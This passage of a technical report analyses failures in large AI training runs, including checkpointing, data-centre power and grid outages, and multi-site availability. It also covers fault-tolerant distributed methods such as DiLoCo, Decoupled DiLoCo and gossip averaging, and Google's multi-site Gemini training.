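| 5 | 10.0% | 1.4% | 8.3% | 19.7% |
| 13.4 | 3.7% | 3.7% | 8.3% | 15.8% |
| 30 | 1.7% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 18.3% |
| 60 | 0.8% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 25.8% |

Getting the interval slightly wrong adds little to the loss. At the best interval, restarts account for more than half of the loss, so a developer would gain more from faster restarts than from tuning the interval further.

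The formula is an approximation that works when the time between failures is much longer than the time between checkpoints. It becomes unreliable at 100,000 GPUs, where M is 18 minutes, but it still gives a rough idea of the size of the problem. With 30-second saves, the best interval would be about four minutes, and saving and repeated work would take up nearly a quarter of the time, before counting any restarts. Meta's figure of 44% counts only the restarts, which amounts to assuming that the run loses almost no work.

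ByteDance's system saves a checkpoint after every training step and slows training by less than 0.9%. It keeps backup copies on other machines in the same job, placed so that an ordinary failure cannot remove both the original and the backup. A site outage can remove both because it takes all those machines offline together. The developer must then wait for the site to return or use a copy stored elsewhere. Wan and colleagues give 30 minutes as a typical interval for saving to remote storage, so a site outage may destroy half an hour of work, compared with a few seconds for a chip failure.

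### Outages of whole sites

Operators rarely publish records of site outages, so these records are much poorer than failure logs. The four incidents below had different causes, and only the Abilene outage definitely affected a large AI training campus.

| Date | Site | What failed | Size | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Digital Realty PDX11, Oregon | Fire in a power cabinet | 250 kVA cabinet | Not reported |
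| Winter 2025–26 | Stargate Abilene, Texas | Cooling and power equipment | Up to 206 MW of IT power | Days at a time |
| July 2026 | Off-grid data centre, Virginia | On-site gas turbines | Not reported | 24 hours, on diesel backup |
| 22 July 2026 | Dozens of data centres, Virginia | Transmission line | About 3,800 MW | Up to 30 minutes, on backup power |

Winter weather disrupted the liquid cooling at Abilene and took several buildings offline for multiple days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI scrap planned 600MW Abilene expansion*. Only two buildings were running AI workloads then, so the outage can have affected at most 206 MW of operating capacity. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* cites reporting by The Information that problems with power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time.

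Those two buildings at Abilene hold about 100,000 GPUs, so a full day offline wastes about 2.4 million GPU-hours. That could be more than all 466 interruptions wasted in Meta's Llama 3 run. The run used about 21 million GPU-hours in 54 days and was productive more than 90% of the time, so its interruptions wasted less than 2.1 million.

The July grid fault was far larger in megawatts but did much less harm. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives the sequence for PJM, the operator of the largest grid region in the United States. At 7:56 a.m., a conductor on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia pulled out of its fitting, apparently because badly tightened bolts had caused overheating. Protection equipment disconnected the line within a twentieth of a second, then tried several times to reconnect it. During these attempts, 2,970 MW of data centres switched to backup power.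 This drop in demand raised the grid voltage, and about a minute later the high voltage caused another 1,099 MW of load to leave the grid. Customers returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

The fault was routine, and PJM officials said the data centres should have stayed connected. Similar events in the same area had involved about 1,500 MW each in July 2024 and February 2025. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) investigated the 2024 event and found that the customers' own protection equipment had caused all the disconnections, according to Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. In a typical data centre, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) switches the load to batteries as soon as the voltage drops. NERC's *Incident Review Large Load Loss* explains that these batteries are not designed to carry the load for long, so diesel generators have to take over if grid power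 does not return.

A site with its own power plant avoids grid faults but depends on its turbines. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) describes a Virginia site that lost all its gas turbines for a day. Diesel backup kept it powered, but residents complained about the fumes and noise.

Backup equipment can also start fires. Risk Logic's *Data Center Electrical Fire Protection* (2026) traces the Oregon fire to a UPS-room cabinet rated at roughly the power draw of two modern AI racks. DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* reports a steep rise in both fires and power failures in one incident register. The number of data centres has also grown, so this rise does not establish that each site has become more dangerous. Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) make the same point about fires in *Annual outage analysis 2026*,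 but they also consider lithium-ion batteries a clear contributing factor.

A network cut leaves the chips with power, so a run confined to one campus might continue through it, but a synchronous run across several campuses would stop, just as it would if one of them lost electricity. In the Uptime Institute's 2026 survey, as reported on longform.social, 23% of respondents named networks as the most common cause of IT service outages, 21% named power and 8% cooling. Donnellan and colleagues found that fibre and connectivity failures were becoming more common and tended to cause longer disruptions.

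### Wear from the training itself

Synchronous training also strains power equipment. The chips compute and wait at the same time, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls with them. Malik (2026), in *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, interviewed more than three dozen power specialists, almost all of whom said the physical stress was evident. One said that gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis had developed cracks, and that the company had installed batteries to reduce the strain. Elsewhere, such batteries have worn out within months or even weeks.

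Developers can reduce the swings in power draw by giving idle chips pointless calculations to do, but this wastes electricity. They can also limit how sharply each chip's power draw changes.

It is unclear how much downtime this wear causes. A person who finances data centres told Malik that some had an uptime of around 80%, but this is a single anonymous source who didn't say how many sites that covered. Donnellan and colleagues write that the frequency and causes of failures at AI training sites are "not yet well understood". They also report a survey in which half of data centre operators had suffered an outage in the past three years, though most of those operators rated their worst outage as negligible or minimal. An operator may run one site or a hundred, so the survey result can't be converted into the availability of a single campus.

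### Why Microsoft's Atlanta site does without backup generators

Microsoft says its Fairwater campus in Atlanta has no on-site generation for its GPUs. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the company chose the site for its reliable grid supply, which can achieve "4×9 availability at 3×9 cost". Four nines means 99.99% availability, or 53 minutes without power per year, and three nines means 99.9%, or almost nine hours. Microsoft says the grid is reliable enough that it can also leave out uninterruptible power supplies and dual power feeds to the racks, which saves money and lets the site open sooner. The statement covers only the GPU fleet, so storage and networking equipment may still have backup power.

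Leaving out backup power is a reasonable trade-off for training. A run that fails every three hours already restarts about 2,800 times a year. If the full 53 minutes of lost power came as 53 separate one-minute cuts, the number of restarts would rise by only 2%. Generators would not prevent those restarts because they take time to start; only batteries could cover the gap. Generators would help in a long grid failure, which Microsoft evidently expects to be rare in Atlanta. The case for leaving out backup power is weaker at sites that mainly run inference, because customers would notice a one-minute cut immediately.

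The 99.99% figure describes what the site can achieve. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* dates the start of operations to October 2025, so there is little operating history to compare it with. Malik reports that Microsoft requires 99.999% reliability from another site, a planned 2.67 GW campus in West Texas, and that the extra engineering has delayed the first power delivery from 2027 to 2028.

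### The availability of a run across several sites

Suppose a developer spreads a run over four sites, each of which is available 99% of the time (p = 0.99), and that the sites fail independently. An ordinary synchronous run needs all four at once:

p⁴ = 0.99⁴ ≈ 96.1%

If the run can continue with any three, it also survives the periods when exactly one site is down. There are four such cases, one for each site:

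p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p) ≈ 96.06% + 3.88% = 99.94%

A single site would be unavailable for 88 hours a year. A run that needs all four sites would be down for 345 hours, and a run that needs any three for about 5 hours. Spreading a synchronous run over more sites therefore makes interruptions more frequent, because an outage at any site stops the run. The long-distance links would add further interruptions. Using more sites reduces downtime only if the training method can continue when a site is unavailable.

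Even then, a tolerant run has no more computing capacity on average than a single campus with the same total number of chips. It runs at full capacity 96.06% of the time and at three quarters of capacity another 3.88%:

0.9606 + 0.75 × 0.0388 ≈ 99.0%

One campus that is available 99% of the time also delivers 99% of its capacity on average. But a multi-site run that can tolerate a missing site slows down for a few days during an outage that would have stopped a single-campus run. It also gets about 3% more computing than a four-site run that cannot tolerate a missing site.

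The size of the benefit depends heavily on how reliable the sites are.

| Availability of each site | All four available | At least three available |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41.0% | 81.9% |
| 99% | 96.1% | 99.94% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.9994% |
| 99.99% | 99.96% | over 99.9999% |

If Microsoft's figure for Atlanta is right and three other sites matched it, a run that needed all four would lose only three and a half hours a year to power failures, so being able to continue without a site would hardly matter. If each site instead had the 80% availability that Malik's source described, a run that could continue with one site missing would be available only slightly more often than a single site. It would have to tolerate two missing sites to do much better.

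Site failures are independent if one does not make another more likely. The July 2026 disconnections were not independent, because one broken line affected dozens of data centres and the first group to disconnect caused the second to follow. Backup power prevented a simultaneous outage, but several campuses without backup on the same grid would not have had that protection. Distant sites can also fail together if an operator installs a faulty software update everywhere at once. Vashishtha's team avoids this by spreading each update over two weeks and never updating two zones in the same region on the same day.

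Even a small shared risk removes much of the benefit. Suppose each site is still unavailable 1% of the time, but 0.2 percentage points of this come from a common cause that disables all four sites together. The run that needs any three sites is then unavailable for about 21 hours a year, four times as long as before. The run that needs all four is available slightly more often than before, 96.6% of the time, because more of the outages overlap.

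### Lost work, stopped time and missing capacity

The availability figures don't include how long each outage lasts. An availability of 99% could mean one outage of three and a half days per year or more than 5,000 one-minute cuts. With four such sites, one-minute cuts would interrupt a synchronous run every 25 minutes on average, and the run would make very little progress between restarts.

An outage can cause three kinds of loss: the work done since the last checkpoint, the time the whole run is stopped, and the capacity of the failed site until it is repaired. The table compares them for a three-day outage at one of four equal sites. It assumes that the run saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes to storage the other sites can reach, and that each restart takes 15 minutes. Losses are in hours of the full run's output.

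| Response to the outage | Lost work | Stopped time | Missing capacity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the site to return | 0.25 | 72.25 | 0 | 72.5 |
| Restart on the other three sites, and again when the fourth returns | 0.25 | 0.5 | 17.9 | 18.7 |
| Continue on three sites without stopping | 0 | 0 | 18.1 | 18.1 |

In a long outage, almost all the benefit comes from being able to use the other three sites. A developer can get most of that benefit with an ordinary synchronous run if the checkpoint is stored outside the failed site and the software can divide the work among fewer chips. Continuing without a stop saves only about another half hour.

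The result is very different for a one-minute power cut. If the whole run waits for the site, it loses about 31 minutes, nearly all of it to repeated work and the restart. If the other three sites keep training while the fourth restarts, the loss is a quarter of 16 minutes, or 4 minutes. Methods that continue without a pause are therefore most useful against short, frequent failures, including the chip failures that appear so often in the logs.

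## Experiments in training that can continue without a site

A synchronous run stops in an outage because every chip needs the averaged gradient at every step. If sites trained separately and combined their results only occasionally, the remaining sites could continue when one failed. Most experiments with this idea build on DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023. A 2026 version, Decoupled DiLoCo, removed the original's requirement that every site take part in each exchange. In simulations, it lost far less computing time to failures than synchronous training did. The models in these tests were small by current standards, and researchers simulated most of the failures.

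### How DiLoCo works

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, divide the chips into groups, which later papers call learners. Each learner has a full copy of the model and its own share of the training data, and could occupy a site of its own. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. All learners start from the same shared parameters, w.
2. Learner i trains alone for H steps, exchanging gradients only among its own chips, and ends with parameters θᵢ.
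3. It sends out the change in its parameters, Δᵢ = θᵢ − w, and the k learners average their changes: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_k) / k.
4. An outer optimiser uses this average to update the shared parameters, and every learner copies the result.

The outer optimiser that worked best was Nesterov momentum:

v_new = w + ηΔ

w_new = v_new + β(v_new − v_old)

The first line moves the shared parameters part of the way along the average change. The second adds momentum, which moves them further in the direction of recent rounds. The researchers used η = 0.7 and β = 0.9. Suppose that in the first round one parameter starts at 1.00 and two learners end with 1.10 and 1.06. The average change is 0.08, so v_new = 1.00 + 0.7 × 0.08 = 1.056. Because v_old is the starting value, w_new = 1.056 + 0.9 × 0.056 ≈ 1.106, slightly beyond both learners. Setting the shared parameters to the learners' average, 1.08 in this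 example, performed poorly in the experiments.

The main experiment used eight learners and a 150-million-parameter model that had already received some ordinary training. Each learner took 64,000 steps and exchanged updates every 500 steps (H = 500), so DiLoCo needed 128 exchanges, while synchronous training would have needed 64,000. At two bytes per parameter, each learner would send about 38 gigabytes over the whole run, compared with 19 terabytes for synchronous training.

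DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, against 15.30 for synchronous training with the same data and computing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. Making exchanges rarer by raising H from 50 to 1,000 increased perplexity by only 2.9%.

The reduction in bandwidth matters more for large models. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) used simulation to estimate the bandwidth needed between sites to train a 405-billion-parameter model with 26-second steps. To keep the chips computing 95% of the time, synchronous training needed 324 gigabits per second (Gbps). DiLoCo needed 34 Gbps when sites synchronised every 100 steps and 13 Gbps when they synchronised every 300.

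### Why the original method waits for every learner

The average in step 3 includes all k learners, so fast learners sit idle until the slowest finishes. If a site loses power, the exchange cannot finish. All-reduce, the usual way to compute such an average, can abort when a single link fails, as Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*.

Training does not require every learner to contribute all the time. Douillard, Feng and colleagues randomly discarded half of all the learners' updates, and perplexity rose by only 2.1%. They also changed the number of learners during training, and found that the final quality depended on the total computing used and little on when it was available. There was not yet a system that could merge whatever updates had arrived and bring an absent learner back.

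### How Decoupled DiLoCo merges updates without waiting

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at Google. A central program, the synchroniser, holds the shared parameters and runs the outer optimiser. Learners communicate with it in the background, without stopping to wait for it or each other.

The software splits the model into 24 fragments of roughly equal size. It synchronises one fragment at each step, returning to the same fragment every 24 steps, and the learners receive the merged version about two steps later. This spreads the traffic evenly, whereas the original DiLoCo sends the whole model in one burst.

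After every step, each learner reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since each fragment's last update. When a fragment's turn comes, the synchroniser waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, has reported, then collects the fragment from those learners. The researchers set the quorum to one in most experiments, so training can advance with a single working learner.

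A quorum of one has an obvious drawback: the synchroniser may merge the first learner's update just before seven others arrive. The system therefore adds a grace window, using time that would otherwise go to waste:

slack = 2 × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to synchronise)

If each step takes five seconds, reaching the quorum takes three and synchronising takes four, the slack is 10 − 7 = 3 seconds. The synchroniser can wait somewhat less than three seconds without delaying any learner.

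Researchers showed how much the window matters by training a 2-billion-parameter model on two generations of Google's TPU chips, using eight learners of different speeds. The scores are averages over text and image benchmarks.

| Quorum | Grace window | Goodput | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 8 learners | No | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| 1 learner | No | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| 1 learner | Yes | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

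Without the window, the system kept every chip busy but produced a much worse model. Adding the window restored quality to roughly the level of the version that waited for every participant.

The synchroniser also gives more weight to learners that have done more:

weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

A learner that processed 24 million tokens in 24 steps has a weight of 24 (in millions). One that took half as many steps of the same size has a weight of 12. One that took all 24 steps with half its chips missing, and so processed half as many tokens at each step, has a weight of only 6, because smaller batches give noisier updates. For each fragment p, the weighted average change is:

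Δ_p = Σ w_m(θ_m,p − Θ_p) ÷ Σ w_m

Here Θ_p is the shared fragment, θ_m,p is learner m's version and w_m is its weight. An absent learner has a weight of zero.

Averaging also shrinks the learners' changes, because they point in almost unrelated directions and partly cancel. With eight learners, the average is only about 1/√8, or 35%, as long as a typical individual change. To correct this, the system averages the lengths and directions separately for most of the model, then recombines them. With 16 learners, this raised the average image score from 28.2 to 33.6.

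### One learner through failure, absence and return

Suppose eight sites each run one learner, and one site loses power. Its learner stops reporting. At the next step, the synchroniser reaches its quorum with the other learners, waits out the grace window and merges the fragment without the lost site. The run loses the work that site had not yet sent, up to about 24 steps' worth for any one fragment. The other seven learners keep training, so the run continues at seven eighths of its capacity.

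If the interruption is short and the learner's memory is intact, the learner resumes from its slightly outdated copy. Each fragment of that copy is overwritten in turn, so the whole copy is up to date after one cycle.

After a long outage, the learner needs a fresh copy of the model. It connects to the synchroniser, waits for the next merged fragment and records its step number. It then requests a healthy learner's parameters and the running averages of its optimiser, which together are about three times the size of the model. The healthy learner sends them once it has received the update with the same step number, and continues training in the meantime. The returning learner stores any fragments that arrive during the transfer, applies them afterwards and rejoins.

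The system limits this recovery to 24 steps so that the returning copy is never too old. The other copies keep training during the transfer unless it reaches that limit. A synchronous run has to pause for the whole transfer when it adds a site back.

### What the simulated failures show

Decoupled DiLoCo estimates how much computing time this saves by simulating clusters with far more chips than the roughly one thousand used in practice. The simulation assumes that each chip fails once a year on average, independently of the others. When one fails, the simulator removes the block of chips around it, adds tens of seconds for reconfiguration and returns the block after a random delay.

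The table compares goodput under three methods. Elastic synchronous training continues without the failed block, but every chip has to pause while the software reconfigures the run.

| Simulated chips | Time between failures | Synchronous, not elastic | Synchronous, elastic | Decoupled, 8 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 3.5 minutes | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 600,000 | 53 seconds | 38% | 69% | 94% |
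| 1.2 million | 26 seconds | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 13 seconds | 18% | 40% | 80% |

Google DeepMind's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares the method's 88% goodput with 27% for synchronous training without elasticity. Elastic synchronous training reaches 58%, so the gain over the better synchronous method is from 58% to 88%. This gain arises because each failure disturbs only one learner, so a run with eight learners has about the same goodput as an elastic synchronous run with one eighth as many chips.

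The simulated chips also fail about three to ten times as often as chips in real clusters, where logs record one interruption per 3.4 to 9.5 chip-years. Meta's run on 100,000 GPUs had a failure every 18 minutes, which is five times the interval in the mildest simulated case. If the losses shrink in proportion, elastic synchronous training would lose about 2% at that scale, and Decoupled DiLoCo less than half a percent. These estimates assume that reconfiguration takes tens of seconds. Decoupled DiLoCo would have a much larger advantage over training that needs the ten-minute restarts Meta measured.

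These figures are for scattered chip failures. A site outage removes a whole learner at once, possibly for days, and a grid failure could remove several. The announcement mentions tests in which training continued after the artificial loss of entire learners, which later rejoined, but it gives no separate goodput for those tests.

The bandwidth comparison also comes from a simulation. For a 5-billion-parameter model trained on eight sites with one-second steps, synchronous training needed 198 Gbps to keep the chips computing 95% of the time, while Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 Gbps. Part of the difference comes from compressing the updates to 4 bits per number. With 16-bit updates, Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3.3 Gbps, a sixtieth of what synchronous training needed. The 4-bit compression seems harmless by itself, as it raised the loss of a 2-billion-parameter model by only 0.09%, but 2-bit compression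 raised it by 32%.

### Model quality and the run across four regions

To test quality, the team trained real models and imposed the simulated failures on them. The simulator produced a list of which learners lost chips and when, and the software reduced those learners' batches to match. All the Decoupled DiLoCo runs in the table had eight learners. "Mixture" means a model that uses only some of its specialised sub-networks for each token.

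| Model and training data | Simulated failures | Text score, synchronous / decoupled | Image score, synchronous / decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | None | 70.1 / 69.8 | 58.7 / 58.8 |
| 5 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | As with 1.2 million chips | 69.7 / 69.8 | 59.4 / 58.6 |
| 5 billion parameters, 72 billion tokens | None | 62.5 / 62.8 | 49.3 / 47.2 |
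| 9 billion parameters, 141 billion tokens | None | 67.8 / 68.0 | 56.2 / 55.3 |
| Mixture, 2.8 billion active parameters, 170 billion tokens | None | 68.4 / 67.9 | 54.9 / 55.1 |

The text scores differ by at most half a point. On images, Decoupled DiLoCo scored lower than synchronous training in three of the five comparisons, by 2.1 points in one, so the team's conclusion that the two methods match is slightly overstated for images. Some of the difference in image scores is noise, since the synchronous model's score rose by 0.7 points when the researchers added failures.

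Further training of the 5-billion-parameter models gave mixed results. Without simulated failures, the decoupled model scored higher than the synchronous one on a mathematics test (35.4 against 23.8) but lower on a general knowledge test (18.6 against 21.4). Because the differences go in opposite directions, neither is strong evidence for or against the method.

The team also ran a 12-billion-parameter model on eight learners spread across four regions of the United States: three in the West, two in the Great Plains, two in the South and one in the Midwest. The links between them carried 2 to 5 Gbps. Each training step took about as long as it did with all eight learners in one data centre, while synchronous training over the same links was more than ten to twenty times slower.

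The amount of data sent at once helps explain that gap. At 16 bits per parameter, the full gradient is 192 gigabits, which takes 38 to 96 seconds to send at those speeds. One fragment is about 8 gigabits, takes 2 to 4 seconds, and can be sent while computing continues. A company planning a large synchronous run would reserve extra bandwidth, but the researchers did not, and they call the comparison "somewhat contrived". They published step times for this run but no quality scores, and did not report any site failing during it.

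### A run that lost real sites

Researchers in the Netherlands and the United States have kept a training run going when sites actually left it. In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026) used DiLoCo to train a 0.6-billion-parameter model on the public supercomputers Snellius, LUMI and Frontier. The three machines are up to 7,400 km apart and use chips from two manufacturers. Each has its own job queue, so sites joined and left as their allotted time began and ended.

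In one run of almost 24 hours, sites left four times, once because of a crash at Frontier. The system can train with any number of active sites. When LUMI and Frontier both dropped out of a three-site run, Snellius continued alone, and the outer optimiser applied Snellius's full change instead of the usual 70%. The software also rejects updates that a returning site computed from an old version of the model.

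In the researchers' system, a coordinator lends out small blocks of text, and a loan expires if the site stops responding. If each site were instead assigned a fixed third of the text, a long outage would leave much of that third unused. Frontier held nine blocks when it crashed. LUMI later trained on five of them and Frontier, after restarting, on the other four. Over the whole run, the coordinator reclaimed 25 of the 2,070 blocks it had lent out, or 1.2%, and no site skipped a block or trained on one twice.

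Training across sites was slower and produced a worse model than training on one machine. The three-site run reached a perplexity of 34.7, against 28.2 for ordinary training on one machine with the same number of steps and tokens. A two-site run took 19 hours 48 minutes, while the single machine needed 5 hours 41 minutes. Most departures happened because a job ended, which is less abrupt than a power cut, but the experiment is still the most direct evidence that training can continue when sites actually leave.

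### Merging without a central synchroniser

Learners can also merge their models by "gossip", in which each one exchanges parameters with one or two others. With random pairs, the two partners average their copies, and the next round brings new partners, so information gradually reaches everyone. For M learners, a round of pairing reduces the squared disagreement between copies, on average, to this fraction:

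(M − 2) ÷ (2(M − 1))

With eight learners, 43% of the disagreement remains after each round, so five rounds with no training in between would remove almost 99% of it. Training keeps adding new disagreement, so the copies never become identical.

*Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon, 2026) combines gossip with DiLoCo's local steps and outer optimiser. With 30 steps between exchanges, the results were close to DiLoCo's. A learner with a slow connection can take fewer steps per round. Suppose a step takes one second and one site needs 60 seconds for a transfer. By the paper's timing formulas, a round of 30 steps takes 2 × 60 + 30 = 150 seconds with all-reduce, but 65 seconds with gossip if the slow site takes only five steps. A failed exchange affects only the partners involved, provided the software can skip or reschedule it.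 The learners still have to agree on each round's random pairs.

Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues tested several mixtures of gossip and full averaging, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 30 billion tokens. They trained on eight GPUs and simulated the network to study training over ordinary internet connections. The last column shows the share of time the chips would spend computing if the connections ran at 200 megabits per second.

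| Method | Perplexity | Time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 14.85 | 1% |
| DiLoCo | 15.52 | 53% |
| Gossip only | 15.83 | 66% |
| Full averaging in the background, plus gossip | 15.60 | 66% |
| Full averaging in the background only | 15.91 | 100% |

When the researchers made 5% of exchanges fail, DiLoCo had to restart its averaging and lost computing time at every bandwidth, while the gossip-only method lost none. But the alternative with the best quality still uses a full average, so it still needs global exchanges. The researchers also say that full fault tolerance remains unsolved, especially when delays are correlated, as they would be in a regional outage.

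Groups have also trained models over the public internet. Palanciyan and colleagues cite OpenDiLoCo and INTELLECT-1 as earlier runs across distant locations. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained by contributors who did not have to trust one another. It has 72 billion parameters, six times as many as the model in Google's four-region run. Home connections are much more restrictive. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues estimate that, at 200 megabits per second, eight GPUs would need 16 weeks to train even their 1.5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with background averaging, and 29 weeks with DiLoCo.

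### What the loss of quality costs

Between merges, the learners' copies of the model drift apart. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that the average of their changes then follows the direction of synchronous training less closely. Adding learners or merging less often makes this worse.

The studies use different measures, but they can be converted to one scale because perplexity is the exponential of the loss (the prediction error that training minimises). The table shows the change in loss relative to synchronous training.

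| Experiment | Parameters | Learners | Steps between merges | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues | 180 million | 8 | 30 | +2.3% |
| Charles and colleagues | 2.4 billion | 8 | 30 | +1.1% |
| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion | 2 | 30 | −0.2% |
| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion | 4 | 30 | +0.3% |
| Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 10 billion tokens | 1.5 billion | 8 | 100 | +2.2% |
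| Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 10 billion tokens | 1.5 billion | 16 | 100 | +5.2% |
| Palanciyan and colleagues | 0.6 billion | 3 | 100 | +6.2% |

The original DiLoCo experiment found a small improvement with eight learners. Charles and colleagues, who tuned the batch size and learning rate separately for each method, found a penalty at a similar model size, so the original baseline was probably not fully tuned. Tuning may also explain part of the large penalty in the supercomputer run. A higher learning rate alone reduced that study's single-machine perplexity from 28.2 to 24.5.

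Long gaps between merges are riskier than the first experiments suggested. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues measured a perplexity of 28.2 with 1,000 steps between merges, compared with 18.7 with 100 steps. The run with the longer gaps had only about 19,000 steps, so its learners merged just 19 times.

A fraction of a percent sounds negligible, but loss falls slowly as models grow. Charles and colleagues found that the loss of synchronous training is proportional to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of parameters and the training data grows in step with N. Computing then grows with N², so:

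share of computing wasted = 1 − (loss ratio)^(−2/0.0953)

About 6% of the computing is wasted with four learners at 10 billion parameters, where the loss ratio is 1.0029, and about 20% with eight learners at 2.4 billion. If each of four sites is available 99% of the time, being able to continue without one of them gains only about 3% in computing. On these numbers, a developer with four reliable sites and fast links between them would lose more computing to the method than to outages. The method is better suited to two learners, which show no penalty, and to sites that fail often or lack the bandwidth for synchronous training.

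This calculation may overstate the penalty for Decoupled DiLoCo, which merges updates differently. With eight learners, its text benchmark scores show no consistent penalty, although benchmarks are too noisy to detect a 0.3% difference in loss. For a 2-billion-parameter model, the average image score fell from 37.6 with eight learners to 33.6 with 16. The team expects larger models and more data to reduce that drop.

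### Frontier models, the synchroniser and memory

Apart from *Covenant-72B*, the largest model in these experiments had 12 billion parameters, while Meta has trained one with two trillion. Charles and colleagues found that the penalty with four learners shrank from 2.0% at 35 million parameters to 0.3% at 2.4 billion. It was still 0.3% at 10 billion, so it may not vanish as models grow.

Bringing a site back also becomes harder. The Decoupled DiLoCo paper calculates that a site can return without causing a pause if sending one copy of the model takes less than about six steps. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters is 16,000 gigabits, so a returning site would need a link of about 530 Gbps with five-second steps, or 130 Gbps with 20-second steps. Both are far more than the 2 to 5 Gbps of the four-region run. With a slower link, the other sites would have to pause for part of the transfer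 or let the returning site stay out longer.

The synchroniser is a possible single point of failure. Google runs it on ordinary processors, which the team considers much more stable than AI chips, and divides it into one part per learner. When a broken chip stops a learner, its part of the synchroniser normally keeps running, but a site outage would probably stop both if they are in the same building. The simulated failures affected only the chips, so they did not test the loss of the synchroniser. If it stopped, the learners could keep training, but their copies of the model would drift apart until it returned. In the worst case, the run would restart from a checkpoint, which the system saves so that the synchroniser and learners are consistent with one another. A developer could protect against a site outage by keeping the synchroniser's parts, or backups of them, away from the sites they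 serve.

Every learner also needs enough memory for a complete copy of the model, which is a minor constraint for a large campus. Training commonly takes around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a two-trillion-parameter model needs about 32,000 gigabytes. That would fit on roughly 170 Nvidia B200 chips, before counting intermediate results, and a campus with 100 MW of IT power can power about 48,000 of them. Memory is a much tighter limit for internet volunteers with one GPU each. The 1.5-billion-parameter model of Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues took up about 30 of the 40 gigabytes on each chip they used. Larger models would have to be split between volunteers, and one person's lost connection could then stop several others.

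## Multi-site training as companies run it

Google has trained its largest models across several data centres since 2023, using ordinary synchronous training rather than methods such as DiLoCo. OpenAI used more than one cluster for GPT-4.5, and Microsoft has built a dedicated fibre network between campuses about 1,100 km apart. These companies have published little about the distances and links involved, and none has described a large run that continued after losing a whole site.

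### Google's Gemini runs

*Gemini* (2023), the technical report on Google's first Gemini models, describes the basic arrangement for training one model across several data centres. Google groups its TPU v4 chips in "superpods" of 4,096. Each superpod split the model among its own chips, and the superpods combined their gradients at every step. When a machine failed, the software restored the run from an intact copy of the model in other chips' memory. Goodput rose to 97%, from 85% in Google's earlier large runs.

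For the next hardware generation, *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes synchronous data parallelism over several pods of 8,960 chips, again in multiple data centres. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. After a local failure, the software dropped the affected "slice" of chips and continued with the rest at about 97% of normal speed. Each reconfiguration took tens of seconds, whereas waiting for replacement machines would have taken ten minutes or more. At four failures an hour, 30-second reconfigurations would take up two minutes of every hour, compared with 40 minutes for ten-minute waits.

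That example is close to what Google measured. The chips were computing 93.4% of the time, and about half of the remainder, or two minutes an hour, went on dropping and restoring slices. The other half went on rare cases in which the software failed to continue with fewer chips. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, report this as a goodput of 93%. But about 4.5% of the computed steps were repeats that engineers ran while debugging the model, and leaving those out gives a lower figure:

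0.934 × 0.955 ≈ 89%

The 97% speed indicates that the failures were small. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 2 to 20 pods, so 3% of its chips would be roughly 540 to 5,400, less than one pod. Losing one of two equal sites would have halved the speed. The surviving site might have been able to continue, because the pods were training copies of the model in parallel and it should still have held a complete one. *Gemini 2.5* gives no example of a run continuing after losing a site.

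The distance between the buildings is also unknown. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* made the same point about the first Gemini model. For Gemini 2.5, Epoch AI suspects Google used two to four neighbouring buildings, possibly in New Albany, Ohio, with a total power of around 40 MW. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* refers more generally to Google training models across several campuses. If the 40 MW estimate is right, Google divided the run because of where its chips were, since a large campus today could hold many runs of that size.

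Google has more recently described much larger systems, but no particular training run. Koley and Singh (2026) write in *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks* that Google spreads AI work across campuses because data is far easier to move than electricity. Google Cloud says it can connect 134,000 of its latest TPUs in one data centre, or more than a million across several sites, into a training cluster.

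Google has also divided its long-distance network into separately controlled parts, so that a fault in one is less likely to spread. When a machine stops, the customer tools that Koley and Singh describe find and isolate it, then let the customer restart the job from a checkpoint. This is a more basic form of recovery than the one used in training Gemini 2.5, and it leaves unclear what happens if a whole site fails.

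### OpenAI, Microsoft and a test over 1,000 km

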